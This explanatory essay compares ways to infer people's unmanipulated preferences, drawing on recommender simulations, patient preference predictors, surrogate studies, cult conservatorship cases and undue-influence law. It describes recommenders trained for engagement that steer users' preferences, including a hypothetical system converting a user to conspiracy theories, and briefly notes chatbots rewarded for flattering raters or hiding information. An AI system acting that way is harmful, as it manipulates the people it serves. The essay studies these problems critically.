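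### What happened to the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, whose true preferences they knew. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. Users chose more predictably when their preferences fell in either of two regions, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving them there. Most users drifted towards one of these regions under a random feed, while a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them to the other.

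The table shows the total worth of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scores highest when judged by the preferences it produced. Judged by the preferences users started with, their choices under that system had slightly negative value. The penalised system gets about 30 per cent less engagement but scores far better on the other two measures. Its training rewarded those two measures, so the scores show that the penalty worked as designed but don't establish that users were better off.

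For these results, Carroll and colleagues used the simulated users' true rules of change, which no company would have. When they used the learned networks instead, the recommenders stayed in the same order but some scores were badly off. Based on preferences under a random feed, the long-term system's estimated score was 2.05 and its true score was −1.09, so the networks overrated the system that most needed a warning. The estimate for the penalised system was much closer, at 3.88 compared with a true score of 4.57.

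In a simulation, researchers know the right answer, so they can check whether a method recovers it, which they can't do with Nora. The networks reproduced the average drift of 1,000 users under a random feed quite well, although they were trained on data from other recommenders. But that test didn't use any individual's history. When Carroll and colleagues tested estimates of what particular users would have preferred, the counterfactual network did somewhat worse. They think this is probably because the estimated starting points were imperfect and the random feed differed from the feeds in the training data.

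The simulation can't show that real people change by the rules the researchers wrote. It also made every user equally open to change, so it left out selection into susceptibility. This could matter a lot in real data, because the method carries over only a user's estimated starting preferences to the counterfactual simulation. If Nora and another user started with the same tastes but Nora was more suggestible, the method would lose that difference.

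### What real histories would have to contain

The choice model is the hardest assumption to defend on a real platform. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that found X's algorithm favours posts that clash with users' values. The researchers suggest that this may happen because people reply to posts they dislike to argue with them. Anyone using a choice model that counted every reply as a sign of liking would conclude that these users wanted more of what angered them.

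Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up fairly well when the choice model was somewhat wrong. A wrong model also predicted choices less accurately, so a company could use prediction errors to improve it. But the researchers acknowledge that different preferences can sometimes lead to the same choices. As with the AI that gives its user heroin, accurate predictions do not guarantee that the inferred preferences are right.

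The histories must also come from varied recommenders. In half of the simulated histories, users saw an even mix of all content four fifths of the time, which closely resembles the random feed that the method had to predict. Real platforms have little reason to show people such a mix. If everyone who started out like Nora got the same kind of feed, we can't tell from their logs how they would have responded to a different kind.

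We can learn about Nora from other users' histories only if everyone's preferences change by the same rules. Carroll and other researchers state this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, and they also assume there are enough people to cover all the relevant states of mind. Even then, a user's first recorded choice comes after years of influence from parents, newspapers and other websites. The method can estimate what Nora preferred when she joined the site, but if the movement had already reached her elsewhere, the "initial" preferences it estimates would include that influence.

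More recently, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) applied part of the idea to real data in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. They fitted a model to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, with one part estimating which posts users see and another estimating which of those they retweet. The model described each month better than repeating the month before did, except in March 2020, when Covid struck Italy. When they simulated a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more accounts and audiences became less separate.

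Pisani and colleagues could check their model against real retweets, but what people retweet is not the same as what they value. Their model also assumes that users never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so it can't represent someone taking up a new interest. And it treats what politicians and news outlets posted as fixed, although those accounts might have posted differently under another feed.

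### Bob, Diana and the same table of numbers

Even if a company knew exactly what a user wants now and what they would have wanted without manipulation, it would still have to decide which preferences its system should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this problem with the example of Bob. A system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

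| System's action | Worth to Bob as he was | Worth to Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |

Over three steps, showing Bob the theories every time is worth −300 by his original preferences and 300 by his new ones. A system that scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for converting him and 30 for leaving him alone, so it converts him.

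Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy, or leave her alone. She hates being nudged while she is tired but is glad of it once she has energy. The numbers in her case are identical to Bob's, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would favor Bob's original preferences and Diana's later ones, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat both cases alike. If it follows the preferences that would have developed without the system, it protects Bob, but Diana stays tired.

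Following Bob's earliest known preferences does not reliably protect him either. If the company's records begin after his conversion, the earliest preferences it has are those of a conspiracy theorist, and the system will act to keep him one. A more cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction. For both Bob and Diana, this rule permits only inaction.

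AI assistants raise the same problem. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. This can reward a chatbot for flattering raters or hiding information from them to win their approval, and that approval may be sincere.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reply to Carroll and colleagues that some users welcome the changes a recommender causes. They call penalising unnatural shifts promising but the use of random lists "lacking". They would ask people about their meta-preferences, which are the preferences people want to have. One of the pair, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. The answers could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, because Diana may want to enjoy exercise, while Bob never wanted to believe in conspiracies.

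This test works well if someone asks before the influence begins. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might also change a person's meta-preferences, and Nora's videos probably changed hers. If she now says that she wants to value loyalty above independence, the movement may have taught her to want that. An observer would then have to look to other people again to estimate what she would have wanted to want without that influence.

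### Experiments on real feeds

Randomised trials don't need a choice model to measure how much real feeds shift people's attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American X users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

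For example, 25.2 per cent of the people who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, against 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The sample is consistent with a true difference of about 1 to 10 points. If we treat the two percentages as exact and assume the algorithm turned nobody against this view, someone who switched and now holds it had a 78 per cent chance (19.6/25.2) of holding it anyway. If the algorithm may have turned some people against the view, the chance could be anything from 0 to 78 per cent.

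Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on these views. One reason may be that the algorithm changes which accounts people follow. Those who had switched to it followed more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. Putting someone on a neutral feed today therefore doesn't show what they would have thought had they always used one. Carroll and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they estimate a user's starting preferences instead of predicting forward from the present.

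The two groups may also have differed from the start. The 24 per cent of participants who had been using the chronological feed were slightly older and more often had degrees. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry. They couldn't rule out that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, affected both which feed people chose and how they reacted to it.

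The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. The study was too small to establish this firmly, but it is the pattern we would expect if susceptible people already differed from the rest. Many of the people who didn't move were Democrats, so an observer who used them to estimate the earlier views of those who did move would overestimate how liberal those views had been.

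The algorithm did not measurably change how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other one, but other changes to a feed can. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, delivered through a browser extension. The alternatives promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news. Over six months around the 2024 election, they narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues narrowed it by 2.1 degrees.

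Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because people who post would adapt. Clementson describes this effect on supply, and neither trial could measure it because every group saw posts from the same pool. It is also unclear how well results from feeds carry over to AI assistants, which can tailor an argument to one person and answer objections.

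The average shifts were small. If scores on Nora's questionnaire have a standard deviation of 2, then 0.12 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point. If a feed moved everyone by that much, a user's present score would be a better estimate of V(0) than any based on other people. But a feed that moved one user in twenty by nearly 5 points and left the rest unchanged would produce the same average, and that is closer to Nora's case.

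## Incapacitated patients: predicting wishes from similar people

An average shift across thousands of users is little help to a doctor deciding whether to keep one unconscious man alive. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when their doctors need a key decision. Most people leave no written instructions, so someone has to estimate what they would want.

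In many countries the guiding rule is substituted judgment, which requires a surrogate, usually a close relative, to choose as the patient would have chosen. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, quote a standard text's version of the question, which is what the patient would decide if he or she "miraculously were to awaken for a few moments". Answering it is close to finding V(0), with an illness in place of Nora's videos. The task is easier in one respect, because a patient in a coma has no V(1) that conflicts with the answer. Researchers can also test surrogates by putting the same questions to people who can still answer and to their relatives.

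### How often relatives are right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises sixteen studies that tested surrogates in this way. In one scenario, the patient is asked to imagine that a stroke has left him in a coma and on a ventilator for months, and that recovery is unlikely. He says whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops, and the surrogate separately predicts his answer. Over 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Doctors did worse than surrogates in several studies.

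The 16 studies contradict the claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, if chance means a coin toss. But a coin toss is too low a standard when nearly everyone wants the same thing. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over who lived with a partner in the same study. Of these, 94.6 per cent would refuse all life-prolonging treatment if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them unable to decide and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain that ability. Partners predicted this correctly 81.3 per cent of the time, were wrong 8.4 per cent of the time and otherwise said they had no idea. A stranger who guessed "refuse" for everyone would have been wrong 5.4 per cent of the time.

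Over 80 per cent of the respondents believed they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt surer were somewhat more accurate but still made many mistakes. Meier and colleagues note that surrogates often assume the patient wants what they themselves would want.

### A rule that ignores the individual

Shalowitz and colleagues wondered whether data about similar people could predict an incapacitated patient's wishes as well as a relative could. They imagined a doctor treating a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. The doctor would enter these facts into a computer and see what share of similar people would want antibiotics.

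Nobody had collected such data, so the researchers tested a much cruder rule based only on the patient's medical outlook. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. They based the rule on opinion surveys. In one, 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

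They then applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. The rule predicts the same answer for every patient in a scenario, so its accuracy in that scenario is the share of patients who gave that answer. Overall, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases.

Surrogates scored ten points higher here than in the full review, probably because the researchers had to leave out many scenarios and the remaining ones were easier. Many scenarios also described the chance of recovery only in words, such as "unlikely". For these, the researchers decided the rule would predict refusal when the description was negative and acceptance when it was positive. This was sensible, but they could see the scenarios when they made that choice. Even so, in these cases, knowing a patient for years seems to have helped predict their wishes about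 as much as knowing what most Americans want.

### Who bears the errors

Two methods can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. Suppose that of 400 patients in a permanent coma, 300 (75 per cent) would refuse life support and 100 would want it. The table compares the majority rule with two invented kinds of surrogate. Surrogates of the first kind are right three times in four, whatever the patient wants. Those of the second kind report their own wishes, which are no more like the patient's than a random person's.

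| Method | Right about the 300 who would refuse | Right about the 100 who would accept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 300 | 0 | 75% |
| Surrogates who are right three times in four | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| Surrogates who report their own wishes | 225 | 25 | 62.5% |

The majority rule is wrong about all 100 people who would want life support. Surrogates who consult only their own wishes are less accurate overall, but they get 25 of those 100 right. In the Swiss survey, guessing "refuse" for everyone would have misjudged about 36 people, all of whom wanted to be kept alive.

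More data about patients would reduce the number of errors but also change who is affected by them. Suppose 80 of the 400 people belong to a religious community, and 60 of those 80 would want life support, as would 40 of the other 320. A rule that follows the majority within each group is right about 60 + 280 = 340 people, or 85 per cent. It is still wrong about the 40 people outside the community who want life support, and it is now also wrong about the 20 inside it who would refuse, whom the cruder rule got right. Any such rule gives answers that vary less than people's wishes do, and it is wrong about those who disagree with most people like themselves.

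Wrongly withdrawing life support is also harder to correct than wrongly continuing it, because doctors can withdraw it later but can't reverse a death. A doctor might therefore withdraw life support only if at least 90 per cent of similar people would refuse it. If 75 per cent would refuse, that doctor would keep all 400 patients alive, 300 of them against their wishes.

### From demographic data to a "digital twin"

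Annette Rid and David Wendler worked out a fuller proposal in 2014, which Funer and Hempeler describe. A large survey would record people's age, sex, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and the treatment they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from the answers of similar people. Hospitals could use the prediction to inform a discussion, or as a default that applies unless the surrogate objects. They could also make it a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values would override.

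The idea is popular with the people it would affect. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 per cent said they would want such a predictor to play a part if a car accident incapacitated them. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made decisions for someone else, and 21 supported the idea if it made surrogates more accurate. The other five said they had done what was best for the patient instead of asking what the patient would have chosen. Many surrogates thought they, not the patient, should decide how to use the predictor. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities.

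Demographic data can't distinguish two people with the same record. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a version based on a large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots. Engineers would further train a general model on one person's emails, posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Doctors could then question the resulting "digital psychological twin".

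Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A demographic predictor might show that most young women of her background would refuse it, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would accept it.

### Tests so far

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted any of these predictors 18 years after the original proposal. They blame the design because, in their view, a predictor that produces a few general preferences, as a written directive does, ignores how patients' options change over days in intensive care and who takes part in the decisions.

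Starke, Schopp and colleagues presented the first working prototype in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information that hospitals are likely to hold, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers tested each version by training it on four-fifths of the participants and predicting the choices of the rest, repeating this until they had covered everyone. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and all three versions were more accurate than the participants' partners.

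Meier and colleagues used the same survey programme, and 63.3 per cent of their respondents wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, and the prototype would have made about a fifth fewer errors than that.

The program's lead over partners is also harder to interpret because partners in the survey could answer "no idea". The averages that Meier and colleagues report imply that roughly one in six did so on the questions about CPR and sedation for unbearable symptoms. Among those who gave an answer, about two thirds were right. The program always answers, so counting "no idea" as a mistake favours it.

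Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic patients built from the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. With only five choices to learn from, it scored 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. It is not yet known how well this carries over to real patients. The method also needs a good sample of the person's own earlier choices, which Nora lacks.

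Park and colleagues gave language models two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had the models answer a social survey as those people would. The models' accuracy was 85 per cent of the rate at which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that 85 per cent accuracy of this kind would far exceed most surrogates. But if participants repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the models matched 0.85 × 80, or 68 per cent, which is the same as the surrogates' average, although the questions were different.

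### The patient's own reasons

Even a very accurate predictor might not satisfy the philosophers Sharadin and John. As Earp and colleagues present their objection, respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than correctly predicting his choice from data about other people. On a strict version of this view, decisions for a patient should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient did take into account, or would have. For example, if 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over fifty would refuse antibiotics in the patient's condition, a patient from that group would hardly have given that statistic as his reason for refusing them.

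In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues say it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment even if nobody knows why. Some preferences may not come from reasoning. If surrogates usually understood patients' reasons, they would probably predict patients' choices better than they do.

Another reply comes from the survey of 1,169 people, most of whom would want doctors to use a predictor. Refusing to look at statistics would itself go against their wishes about how others should decide for them. By the same argument, using a predictor would go against the wishes of the 15.2 per cent who opposed the idea.

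Funer and Hempeler make a more moderate version of the objection. When people write an advance directive, they make a choice, and others should respect it as a choice. A prediction is only evidence about what someone would prefer, so it ranks below a directive, however accurate. The designers of the personalised predictor accept this ranking.

The objection limits what a prediction can justify, but it doesn't make the prediction less likely to be right. It is strongest when there is direct evidence of the patient's wishes. If a patient once refused antibiotics and explained why, we learn little more about him from what other men wanted. Nora left neither an explanation nor a directive, so without statistics about other people, her guardian would have to rely on her present values or someone's opinion of what is good for her.

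### Does personal data solve the problem?

The personalised predictor was meant to meet this objection, but critics doubted that it could. Starke and Jox, who later built the Swiss prototype, warned that a language model might default to the views most common in its general training data. Others noted that small changes in the wording of a question can change the model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that these are technical problems to be settled by experiment, and that humans are sensitive to wording too. They add that no surrogate could meet the demand that a prediction be certain to match the patient's wishes.

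Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better engineering would not help. If a patient's messages and records contain statements that bear on the decision, the family should read those statements. Training a model on them discards who the patient was talking to, when, and whether it was a joke. If there are no such statements, the model relies on patterns from other people and presents the result in the patient's own style, so the family may mistake a statistic about strangers for the patient's own view.

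One of Earp and colleagues' own examples supports Marchegiani. They imagine a model that justifies its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. Once the family has the email, the prediction seems to add little. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find such passages, quote them exactly with their date and source, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the passages meant.

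Her two cases leave out a third, in which the records hold many weak clues but no clear statement. Suppose a patient's records show ten habits or remarks, each 1.3 times as common among people who would refuse a treatment as among people who would accept it. A relative might reasonably dismiss each one. But if the clues are independent, they multiply the odds of refusal by 1.3¹⁰, about 14, which raises an even chance to 93 per cent. In practice the clues would overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

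This advantage of prediction over search depends on data about other people. Nora's emails don't show that a habit is 1.3 times as common among those who refuse. Someone has to learn that from people whose wishes are on record, and then assume that the habit means the same thing in Nora. A personalised predictor therefore needs data about comparable people, much as the recommender model needed other users' histories to interpret Nora's log.

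Personal data can also be misleading when the person has been manipulated. Earp and colleagues count it as an advantage that their predictor could learn from a patient's last weeks or months, when relatives may not have seen the patient. For Nora, the data from that period would be messages she wrote after the videos had changed her. A model trained on them would predict V(1) very well. An analyst would need to know when the influence began and discard everything from the past three years.

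### Testing on people who can answer

A comatose patient cannot say whether a prediction is right, and will never be able to if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies. A patient who recovers can answer, but the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues therefore defend the usual test, in which researchers compare predictions with the wishes competent people state for imagined scenarios. They suggest also testing predictions on people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict each person's wishes from earlier data, ask the person shortly before the loss, and ask again after any recovery.

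Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, and so should not recommend refusing a drip because the patient has a morbid fear of needles. But even for ordinary patients, the tests score predictions against what people say they would choose, including choices that come from fear or error. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, found that older Swiss people who overestimated how many patients survive CPR were more likely to want it. A program could therefore score well by learning who holds that mistaken belief.

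Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A prediction that matches what a patient wants today may therefore be wrong in two years.

The test is weaker still for someone whose values an influence has changed. It measures a predictor's accuracy only for people who can report the values it is trying to predict. Stroke patients may be unable to answer, but their values usually don't affect whether they have a stroke. The people Nora's movement swayed, however, may already have had different values from those it didn't sway.

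| | People | Predictions that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The videos would not sway them | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| The videos would sway them | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Everyone | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The researchers would report 75 per cent, because they can't yet tell which ten people the videos would sway. For someone like Nora, the correct figure is 30 per cent.

Asking people after they watch the videos doesn't help. The 90 would still give the answers the predictor was meant to match, but the ten would report their new values. If the researchers treated the ten's answers as correct, they would mark correct predictions of V(0) as mistakes, and might adjust the predictor until it reproduced the values the movement had taught.

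A better test would follow Earp and colleagues' suggestion about people close to losing capacity. Researchers could record a group's values, wait until a movement had swayed some of its members, and then check the predictor against those members' earlier records. This would reveal the 30 per cent. The test would take years and need a large group, and it would still assume that the swayed people's values would otherwise have stayed much the same, and that Nora resembled them. But it would test the predictor on people who had been swayed, which none of the hospital studies does.

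### Children with no earlier values to recover

Substituted judgment assumes that the patient once had settled values. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) ask what prediction could do for patients who never had them. They begin with Hannah, a 12-year-old whose heart failed after treatment for leukaemia. Her doctors expected her to die within months without a transplant, but she refused one. The case is based on a real girl who later changed her mind, had the transplant, and said at 18 that she was glad.

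Hannah has no earlier autonomous values to recover, so Wilkinson and colleagues consider predicting her future ones. One could predict what the adult Hannah would choose if she could return to the moment of decision, or whether she will be glad of what others chose. The answers can differ, because people may come to be glad of an operation they would never have agreed to, after living with the result has changed them.

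Some choices may create the preference that later seems to justify them. Suppose 80 of every 100 children who receive treatment A later prefer A, and 80 of every 100 who receive B later prefer B. A program that always predicts that a child will endorse the treatment given is right 80 per cent of the time, but it can't help anyone choose between A and B. Wilkinson and colleagues mention puberty blockers as a disputed example, without taking a side. The treatment may make adolescents more likely to want hormones later, or doctors may have given it to those whose wishes would have lasted anyway.

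When a choice can be fatal, the evidence from adults looking back is also biased, because it includes only those who survived. If Hannah had died at 13, nobody could have learned whether she would have come to regret refusing.

Wilkinson and colleagues think prediction is most promising for children who can't yet decide but will be able to later. Researchers could eventually check the predictions by asking them, though they might have to wait many years. Even then, a prediction could only inform a judgement about the child's best interests. One suggestion for getting evidence sooner is to test such programs on smaller matters, such as how people will feel about exam results. Success there would be only weak evidence that the programs could predict how someone will feel about a heart transplant.

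The method does not work for children who will never have the capacity to decide. None of them become adults with capacity who could report their preferences, so an analyst could only use the later preferences of children without the impairment. But growing up with a severe impairment or a fatal illness probably changes what a child values. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that doctors should rely on the child's best interests, giving some weight to what the child wants now.

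A child Nora's movement had raised from birth would present a similar problem, even if she grew up healthy and could speak for herself. The definition of V(0) still applies to her, but she has no values from before the influence. Without it, her values would depend almost entirely on which other family we imagine raising her, and comparison people can show only what children from families like that one tend to value.

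## Religious converts and disputed wills: relatives' expectations as the standard

A person who converts to an unpopular religion or leaves a surprising will has said clearly what they want, unlike a comatose patient whose relatives must speak for them. The family may still ask a court to disregard those wishes, arguing that someone manipulated the person. Often the main evidence is that the person's choices differ from what the family expected.

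In the 1970s the Unification Church, founded by the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon, attracted a few thousand members in the West. Most were young, middle-class and well educated. In *The Unification Church*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2018) describes how bewildered their parents were. Their children had given up promising careers to spend long hours raising money, and were willing to marry strangers Moon chose. Many parents could think of no explanation except brainwashing. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the movement, while others asked the courts for legal control over them.

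### Five converts in San Francisco

In March 1977 a San Francisco judge appointed the parents of five adult members of a church as their temporary conservators, with power to decide where they lived. State law allowed a conservator for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons", and the parents' lawyers argued that the church had brainwashed the five through hunger, lack of sleep, isolation, fear and guilt. The California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977) describes the evidence.

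Some of the evidence concerned what the converts had been like before they joined. Barbara Underwood's father testified that his daughter, now 25, had been curious and critical, with broad interests. After four years in the church, she seemed childlike and cared about almost nothing else. His testimony provides a baseline, which nobody has for Nora, but it relies on a worried father's memory, and people in their early twenties often change a good deal anyway.

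The parents' psychiatrist interviewed each of the five converts for about an hour and a quarter. He found symptoms that he said were absent in the average person of their age and background, and their answers seemed inconsistent with those of their "non-cult peers". In effect, he compared them with a matched group. The comparison could show that the converts were unusual, but a novice nun would also seem unusual beside other women of her age and background. The converts' own psychiatrist testified that their experiences were no more than what usually accompanies religious devotion.

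It would have been better to compare converts with equally devout people whom nobody suspected of being brainwashed. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, complains that few studies of new religions had control groups. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a feature was unique to one movement or just as common in conventional institutions.

The hearing lasted over two weeks. The trial judge said he was influenced partly by seeing "the love here of a parent for his child". That love was a reason to believe the parents were sincere, but it wasn't evidence of what their children would have valued without the church.

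The appeal judges cancelled the orders for two of the five, John Hovard and Jan Kaplan, for three reasons:

- The law was too vague to apply to beliefs. A court can measure how much money someone has lost to a swindler, but it has no agreed truth against which to measure religious deception. Advertising also exposes everyone to artful persuaders.
- The state could force treatment only on people too disabled to provide themselves with food, clothing or shelter, and these converts were not.
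- Asking whether faith or coercion had changed the converts meant questioning whether their faith was valid, and the constitution protects religious belief from that kind of inquiry.

The judges did not rule out that the church had manipulated the converts. They accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and that some of the testimony, if believed, supported the parents. But they held that a family that thought brainwashing had made someone ill had to use the mental health laws, with their safeguards, and wrote, "To do less is to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control."

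Less than three weeks after the trial judge's order, the other three converts had dismissed their lawyers and consented to the conservatorships. Underwood's lawyers told the court that they could not establish whether she had done so freely. Time away from the church may have restored the values these three would have had without it, or their parents may have put them under a second influence as strong as the first. Their new statements fit both explanations, just as their earlier statements had fitted both conversion and brainwashing.

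Campaigners kept pushing for laws that would give parents custody of adult converts. According to Barker, the public became more receptive to claims of brainwashing after November 1978, when over 900 followers of the religious leader Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana.

California's courts later turned to how recruiters behaved. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), two former members of the Unification Church said that its recruiters had denied belonging to it and then used mind control on them. The California Supreme Court ruled 6 to 1 that the two could sue for fraud, because the state must protect religious belief but may restrict religious conduct, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. A jury can decide whether a recruiter lied without comparing the convert with anyone else.

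### Who joined and who stayed

If the church's methods were as powerful as many parents feared, most people who encountered them should have joined. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) describes testing this by following more than a thousand people who agreed to attend residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book on the study, Sexton (1984) reports that about 4 per cent of attendees were full-time members two years later.

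Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, found much the same in the United States. Of the people who started a 21-day programme, 71 per cent left after the first two days and 9 per cent eventually joined.

These figures show that people could resist the workshops and that the effects could be undone, but not that those who joined did so freely. An influence that fails on nine people can still overwrite the values of the tenth. The visitors had also all agreed to attend, so they were probably more open to the church than most people.

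The second figure may have mattered more to parents. If 100 of every 1,000 visitors joined and 40 were still members two years later, a new recruit had about a 60 per cent chance of leaving within two years without anyone's intervention. Barker reports that converts kidnapped by deprogrammers often went back to the movement more fanatical, and no longer trusted their parents. Even growing up in the movement did not fix people's values permanently, since a large majority of the first generation raised in it have left.

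To learn who was susceptible, Barker compared members with people who attended a workshop without joining and with a control group with no involvement. BRIN, a database of British surveys on religion, lists 224 members and 217 workshop visitors in her study. She also interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

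According to Sexton, no trait clearly marked members as unusually suggestible. British members resembled the British control group more than they resembled American or other European members. They did not tend to come from unhappy families. The groups differed most on a question about what their ideals in life had been when the church approached them. Members often chose the answer that they had wanted "something" but did not know what, rather than an answer such as career success.

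This looks like selection into susceptibility. If so, the visitors who didn't join are a poor guide to what the members would have valued, and so are the expectations of parents who had pictured a career for their child. A son who gave up a good job to sell flowers for Moon may already have cared less about the job than his parents thought. But members gave this answer after joining, and Barker notes that people's accounts of their conversion become more selective over time. Some may have been describing their earlier selves as the church had taught them to.

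In Galanter's study, people who joined the church had weaker personal ties outside it than those who dropped out late in the programme, although both groups felt equally close to the church and believed equally in its teachings. If those weaker ties included family ties, the relatives of people who joined may also have known them less well than most relatives would.

CREST's *twist how beliefs may come and go* gives an example of how converts can differ from other people before they convert. Vegetarians are likely to be drawn to religious groups that teach people to avoid meat. A family that eats meat could easily blame the group for a preference the convert already had.

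Former members may not be ideal witnesses, even though they have seen the movement from inside and no longer belong to it. Barker reports that those who left on their own condemn their movements considerably less than those who were deprogrammed. Most supporters of the brainwashing theory relied on former members, especially deprogrammed ones.

Sexton reports that Barker found joining Moon's church to be much closer to a rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing. The evidence supports this for most visitors, but it does not rule out deception. Recruiters showered visitors with affection, never left them alone and withheld important facts about the church. Among American members, 18 per cent said they had not realised until after joining that it was Moon's church.

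### A will that surprises the family

After someone dies, a judge can set aside their will for undue influence, which the ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence* describes as overriding the volition of a vulnerable person. Persuasion, flattery and appeals for sympathy are allowed, even from someone who hopes to inherit. Influence becomes undue only when the will expresses the influencer's wishes instead of the dead person's.

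Leslie (1996), in *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom*, lists what American courts usually consider:

- whether the person trusted or depended on the alleged influencer, which lawyers call a confidential relationship
- whether the influencer helped to procure the will
- how susceptible the person was
- whether the person had independent advice
- how far the influencer controlled the person's finances
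- how long the two had known each other

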